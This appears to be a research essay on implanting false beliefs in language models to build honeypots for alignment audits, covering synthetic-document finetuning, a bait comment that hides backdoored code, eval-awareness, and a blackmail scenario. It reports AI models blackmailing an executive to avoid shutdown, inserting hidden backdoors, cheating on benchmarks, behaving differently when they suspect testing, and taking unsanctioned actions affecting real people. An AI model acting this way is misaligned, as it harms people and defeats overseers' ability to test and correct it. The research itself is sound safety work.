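Researchers can also use false beliefs in honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, such as a chance to blackmail an executive. Honeypots reveal how a model acts when it thinks the situation is real. If the model suspects a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of alignment, because a misaligned model would also have a reason to behave well.

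An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether the model thinks the situation is real. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned. A misaligned model takes the bait 80% of the time if it thinks the situation is real and 5% of the time if it suspects a test. An aligned model takes it by mistake 1% of the time in either case. If the model leaves the bait alone while thinking the situation is real, the probability that it is misaligned falls from 10% to 2.2%. If it suspected a test, the probability falls only to 9.6%.

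### What the model has to believe

An implant can serve as the bait by making the model believe that some visible act would help it misbehave. It can also give the model a false belief about its situation, for example that nobody is monitoring the conversation. Wang and colleagues point out that an implant of this second kind may only need to make the model less certain, without fully convincing it.

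How certain a misaligned model must be that a situation is real before it misbehaves depends on the stakes. Suppose it gains G by misbehaving in a real situation and loses L by misbehaving in a test. If t is the probability it gives to a test, it expects to gain from misbehaving when (1 − t)G > tL, or t < G/(G + L). If the loss is nine times the gain, t must be below 10%. If the loss is close to zero, the model expects to gain unless it is almost certain that it is being tested.

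A claim about the model's whole situation implies many other claims. If a mailbox belongs to a real company, the dates in it should fit the current date, the tools should act on working systems, the documents should agree with one another, and the people mentioned should exist outside the conversation. The claim also has to fit what the model knows about testing, which may include published descriptions of earlier honeypots.

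Most of these beliefs aren't in the weights, unlike those that depend on the law of gravity. The model forms them after training, as it reads the conversation, so synthetic documents can't change them in advance. It also has to read the emails and use the tools to do its task. The argument from dependence requires that the dependent beliefs stay in place and that the model uses them. Both premises are therefore easier to satisfy here than for a law of physics.

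An implanted belief about one new event, such as a company changing its email provider last month, contradicts almost nothing, and the training documents can cover most of its consequences. The entrenchment hypothesis predicts that this belief and an implanted belief that the model's developer has stopped running tests will both survive direct questions, but that the belief about testing will weaken as the model reads more material that doesn't fit it.

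Considering prior plausibility might lead to a different prediction. Most of a deployed model's conversations are with real users, so "this conversation is real" could start out more probable than many invented events. But tempting opportunities for blackmail are rare outside tests, so the claim may become implausible once the model reads the scenario. A fair comparison would measure plausibility after the model has read it. The honeypot experiments with implanted beliefs didn't include this comparison, but they show how firmly a model needs to hold a belief for the honeypot to work.

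### A code comment as bait

Wang and colleagues gave a model a system prompt telling it to write the code users asked for and hide a subtle backdoor in it. They also used SDF to implant the claim that human reviewers always ignore code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". An honest programmer has little use for this claim, but a saboteur could use such a comment to hide a backdoor, which researchers could then find by searching for the comment.

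With the malign prompt, the model almost always tried to insert a backdoor, and after SDF it sometimes also added the comment. Yet when the researchers showed it full accounts of the true and false worlds, it almost never judged the implanted claim to be true. The honeypot therefore worked even though the belief failed the strictest test of survival. This may be because a saboteur loses little by adding a comment that turns out to be useless. The training may also have made such comments familiar.

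SDF was unnecessary here, because stating the claim in the system prompt also led the model to take the bait. In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues found that a system prompt worked at least as well as SDF for plausible claims, but much worse for egregious ones. They expect SDF to be more useful when a model ignores claims in its prompt that it disbelieves. Their saboteur was also easy to catch because it was following an explicit instruction. They suggest testing models trained to conceal their misalignment.

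### One model for any false fact

Sutradhar and Roger trained a single model to accept claims placed in a special tag in its prompt, a method they call prompt-conditioned SDF. An audit might need to test dozens of false beliefs, so using one such model could save many training runs. They trained the main version, based on Qwen3-8B, on about 527,000 examples covering 1,025 facts.

Documents made up 94% of the examples. A model trained only on documents often asserted the false claims even without the tag. The researchers therefore added ordinary instructions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, and trained the model to answer them as the original model had. They also included documents about true facts so that the model wouldn't learn to associate the tag with falsehood.

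Training on more facts raised the model's belief in claims it had never seen. On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Each further tenfold increase after the first 100 facts added only about 0.1, which suggests that the model mainly learned a general habit of treating the tag's contents as known.

The habit carried over less well to 50 false claims from two public datasets. With 4,000 training facts, the belief rate was about 0.6 on these claims and 0.76 on unseen claims from the researchers' own collection.

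With this method, the model reads no documents about the particular claim, so training doesn't specifically change the beliefs that contradict it. If the entrenchment hypothesis is correct, the claim should be easier to dislodge than an ordinary SDF implant.

The results fit this prediction. For claims that didn't concern events after the cutoff, the model used the tagged fact in questions about consequences and in rough estimates nearly as often as a model trained on that fact alone. But the ordinary SDF models did better in every class when a question presupposed the truth, and they resisted push-back better. In a test with 80 facts, the prompt-conditioned model still asserted the false claim after two objections in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

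Intact dependents are only one possible explanation. The model can see that the claim came from its prompt, and may treat a user's objection as a newer instruction. Each ordinary SDF model had also trained on 10,000 documents about its one claim.

### What the Jacobian lens shows

A model could act on the tagged fact while still representing it as false, so Sutradhar and Roger examined its activations with the same Jacobian lens they used on the ordinary SDF models. For each layer, the lens has a matrix J that approximates how that layer's activation h affects the final layer. They multiplied h by J and passed the result through the model's usual output step to get a ranking of words. They then counted how many of the top ten were on a list of 50 English and Chinese terms for falsehood or confusion.

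The table gives the average count in the middle layers just after the model has read the tagged fact.

| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsehood terms in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Ordinary SDF | False, and the subject of its training | 0.006 |
| Ordinary SDF | False, but not in its training | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |
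| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |

The prompt-conditioned model shows no sign of registering the tagged claim as false, but it may have learned not to check what is in the tag rather than to believe it. In another test, false statements in the system prompt without the tag produced a count of 1.74 in the original model and just over 0.3 in the trained models. Training had therefore made the models less likely to flag false statements in the system prompt even when the tag was absent. With the tag, the trained models' count fell almost to zero.

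A low reading also doesn't guarantee a firm belief. Across the 80 facts, the prompt-conditioned model's readings barely correlated with how often it kept the claim under pushback (0.03, 95% interval −0.20 to 0.26).

### Why rewarding belief weakens the measure

Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the claim without citing the prompt, even in its reasoning. The model's belief rate then matched that of ordinary SDF on some tests. But leaving out the source is evidence of belief only if a model that is merely following its prompt tends to mention it. Suppose such a model leaves out the source 10% of the time, and a model that believes the claim leaves it out 90% of the time. An answer that doesn't cite the prompt then favours belief by 9 to 1. If training teaches the prompt-following model to leave out the source 90% of the time too, its score goes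 up, but the same answer no longer favours either explanation.

Some of the researchers' unsuccessful runs illustrate the problem. One version of the reward gave credit for indirect references to the prompt. The belief rate reached 0.95, but on direct questions the model cited the prompt in 78% to 93% of the responses that followed the claim. In another run, the model reached a perfect belief rate by writing almost no reasoning, which left little text where it could mention the tag.

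The lens is a more independent check because its readings weren't part of the reward. After the reinforcement learning, claims with higher readings were less likely to survive push-back, with a correlation of −0.37. The readings were therefore still somewhat informative, though training on the reward could also have changed the activations.

### The first attempts at an audit

Sutradhar and Roger then tried the method in a blackmail scenario from earlier research at Anthropic. The model plays Alex, a company's email assistant. It learns from the inbox that an executive named Kyle will shut it down at 5 pm, and that Kyle is having an affair. The researchers counted how often the model used the affair to pressure him.

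The 8-billion-parameter models almost never blackmailed Kyle, so the results come from Qwen3.6-27B. The original model blackmailed him in 121 of 240 runs, and the model trained with prompt-conditioned SDF and reinforcement learning did so in 33 of 240. The training changed the behaviour that the audit was meant to measure.

They then told the trained model that the mailbox was a live corporate account and that the scenario was a real deployment.

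| Where the claim appeared | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 13 of 120 |
| In the tag | 8 of 120 |
| In the system prompt, without the tag | 13 of 120 |
| In the user's message | 20 of 120 |

None of these differences was clear, and the tag showed no advantage over ordinary text. But without any added claim, the model's output mentioned being in a test in only 5 of 120 runs, so there was little suspicion to remove. The tag didn't help in this scenario, but the audit can't show whether an implant would help with a model that suspects a test.

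The tag did no better at giving the model a goal. Across four goals, the model blackmailed Kyle in 42 of 240 runs when the system prompt stated the goal as its own and in 23 of 240 when the tag described it as a fact about Alex. The model may have treated the tagged version as information rather than as a reason to pursue the goal. Sutradhar and Roger don't claim that the model believed any of these facts about its situation, since it may just have been going along with what it was told.

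### How much current models suspect tests

More capable models suspect tests more often, and this can change what they do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge linked internal signs that the model thought it was being tested to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives tentative results from one honeypot. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of normal runs and 7% of runs where the prompt said it was in a benchmark. Its predecessor cheated in 57% and 53%, respectively.

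A model's behavior on a test may depend more on what it thinks the test measures than on whether it suspects a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling agents they were being evaluated made no significant difference to their success on safety tests. Telling them the test's correct purpose shifted their success substantially in one direction, and telling them an incorrect purpose shifted it substantially in the other. An implanted belief that hides a honeypot's purpose might therefore be more useful than one that denies the honeypot is a test.

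Models also make the reverse mistake of treating real people as simulated. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a security test by the UK AI Security Institute. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

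This counts against a simple version of the entrenchment hypothesis. A false belief about the whole situation has many other beliefs that depend on it, but it can still guide a model's actions if the model explains away the evidence or doesn't use relevant information it has. However, nobody deliberately implanted this belief, and it may have persisted because it allowed the model to continue with its task.

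### Whether deception costs trust

Wang and colleagues warn that if models come to expect people to modify their beliefs routinely, they may trust human statements less, including true ones. Developers could then have trouble convincing a model that an emergency is real or that they will honor an agreement.

Suppose developers say "this is a real deployment" in every real deployment and in a fraction f of tests. A model with accurate information about this policy should multiply its odds that the situation is real by 1/f when it reads the statement. If the statement appears in one test in twenty, the odds rise twentyfold. If it appears in every test, the odds stay the same, even when the statement is true.

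One argument against implanting false beliefs is that it leaves a model with few sources to trust. Models already encounter false claims in web text and from users, and this would make the finetuning data, which developers choose themselves, unreliable too. Wang and colleagues add that current models often express discomfort at the idea of learning false information, but leave open whether such preferences deserve moral consideration.

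They recommend caution about using SDF outside research. They suggest that a developer who does use it on a widely deployed model tell the model that it has undergone SDF, though not necessarily which facts are false, and announce the decision publicly. Similarly, a virology lecturer could warn students that the course contains some deliberate errors to hinder misuse, and the students might still trust the lecturer on other subjects.

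Limiting deception to research models may not stop deployed models from becoming distrustful, however. A honeypot works best when a research model can't tell that it isn't deployed, which gives a deployed model reason to doubt that it really is deployed. Another reply is that SDF adds little to the problem because researchers already tell models many false things in tests. But even if those tests have already reduced models' trust, reducing it further could still do harm.

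The available evidence on side effects suggests that models become more credulous, not more distrustful. Sutradhar and Roger asked their models whether 24 real and 24 invented things, such as rivers and minerals, were real. The original model gave the invented ones an average probability of 0.008 of being real. This rose to 0.116 after prompt-conditioned SDF and 0.343 after ordinary SDF, while confidence in the real ones stayed at about 0.95. The models were small and hadn't been told about the deception, whereas the objection concerns models that know developers sometimes deceive them.
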